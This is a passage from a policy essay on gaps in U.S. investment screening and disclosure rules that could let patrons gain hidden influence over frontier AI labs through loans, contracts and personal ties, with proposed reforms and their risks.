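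A patron can also gain influence over a lab by lending it money. CFIUS doesn't normally treat a loan as an investment unless the loan gives the lender rights like an owner's or the borrower is about to default. A private lab doesn't have to publish its loan agreements, even if they let a lender veto the sale of important assets. Supply contracts can give a patron just as much leverage, and companies that have to publish these contracts often black out the sensitive terms.

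Personal ties are the hardest to see. A listed company must disclose many of its dealings with its own directors and executives, and how many of its shares they have pledged as security for loans. But if a patron gives an executive money or hires the executive's relative, the company isn't a party to the deal and may not know about it. At a private lab, the public wouldn't even learn about the pledged shares.

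Political leaders can have similar ties. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The parties signed it four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and didn't announce it. Later that year, his administration agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the timing doesn't prove that the investment led to the chip agreement. But CFIUS answers to the president, so it is a poor safeguard against a patron who has business ties to his family.

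### What could close the gaps?

Most of the rules needed to fill these gaps already exist somewhere. Legislators could extend New York's 5% threshold to listed labs and count non-voting shares, large loans and supply contracts. They could also make senior insiders report large personal loans and gifts from people with an interest in the lab. This would be fairly cheap, because there are only a few frontier labs and they already know most of their investors and lenders. These rules would miss a patron who split his stake among friends, unless the law also required disclosure of who was really behind each investor, as the EU's regulation does. The fines would have to be much higher than $1,000 a day.

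Screening passive funds more closely would add legal fees and delays. Britain handled about 147 notifications for each final order in 2025–26, and in almost every case the companies had to pay lawyers and wait. Labs might also lose investors, since a Gulf fund facing long reviews in America could invest in a competitor elsewhere. In February 2025 Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries, partly to avoid this. Requiring funds to name their large foreign investors without making them wait for approval would deter less investment, but it wouldn't stop any investor the government objected to.

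Britain screens domestic investors as well as foreign ones. If the United States did the same, it would cover the most obvious gap in its screening, but it could also make a power grab easier. A president could keep his critics out of the labs, approve his friends, and demand concessions in return for approval. In June 2025 Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel only after the companies gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. His defenders can say that this protected American jobs and steel production. A similar share in a frontier lab would give a president direct power over it.

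Disclosure is less open to this abuse, but a ruler could still use a confidential list of owners to find out whom to pressure. Publishing the largest stakes and loans would let courts, journalists and rival parties see the same information. The owners would lose some privacy, which seems reasonable when they have billions of dollars in a frontier lab.

Neither approach would catch a patron whose plans changed after he invested. CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless someone misled it or broke the conditions of its approval. An investor could answer a review honestly, pass it, hold his shares for years and then offer to help an insider take power, without buying anything new for officials to review.
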